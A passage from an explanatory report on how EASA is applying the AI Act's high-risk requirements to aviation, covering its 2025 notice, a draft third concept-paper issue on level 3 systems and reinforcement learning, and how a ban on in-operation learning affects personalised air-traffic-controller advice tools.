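The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation through aviation's own rules, which EASA is still preparing. EASA says the 2025 notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to those requirements, and in September 2026 it still described the notice as a proposal. A second notice is to connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned to issue this second notice in 2026. The regulations EASA lists for this work include those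 on controller licensing, air traffic services and ground equipment.

The newest text is the draft third issue of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to level 3 systems that may operate with no person present, and to reinforcement learning, the family of methods used for MAHALO's optimised advice and TAPAS's decisions.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade publisher's article, EASA states that under the 2025 proposal certified systems may not keep learning while in operation. This rule could affect personalised advice more than any requirement to explain, because software could not adapt itself to a controller during a shift. Developers would have to retrain systems offline and document each update, so a separate learned model for every controller would presumably mean many more updates to check. An adjustable margin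 avoids this difficulty because the controller changes a setting and the model stays the same.
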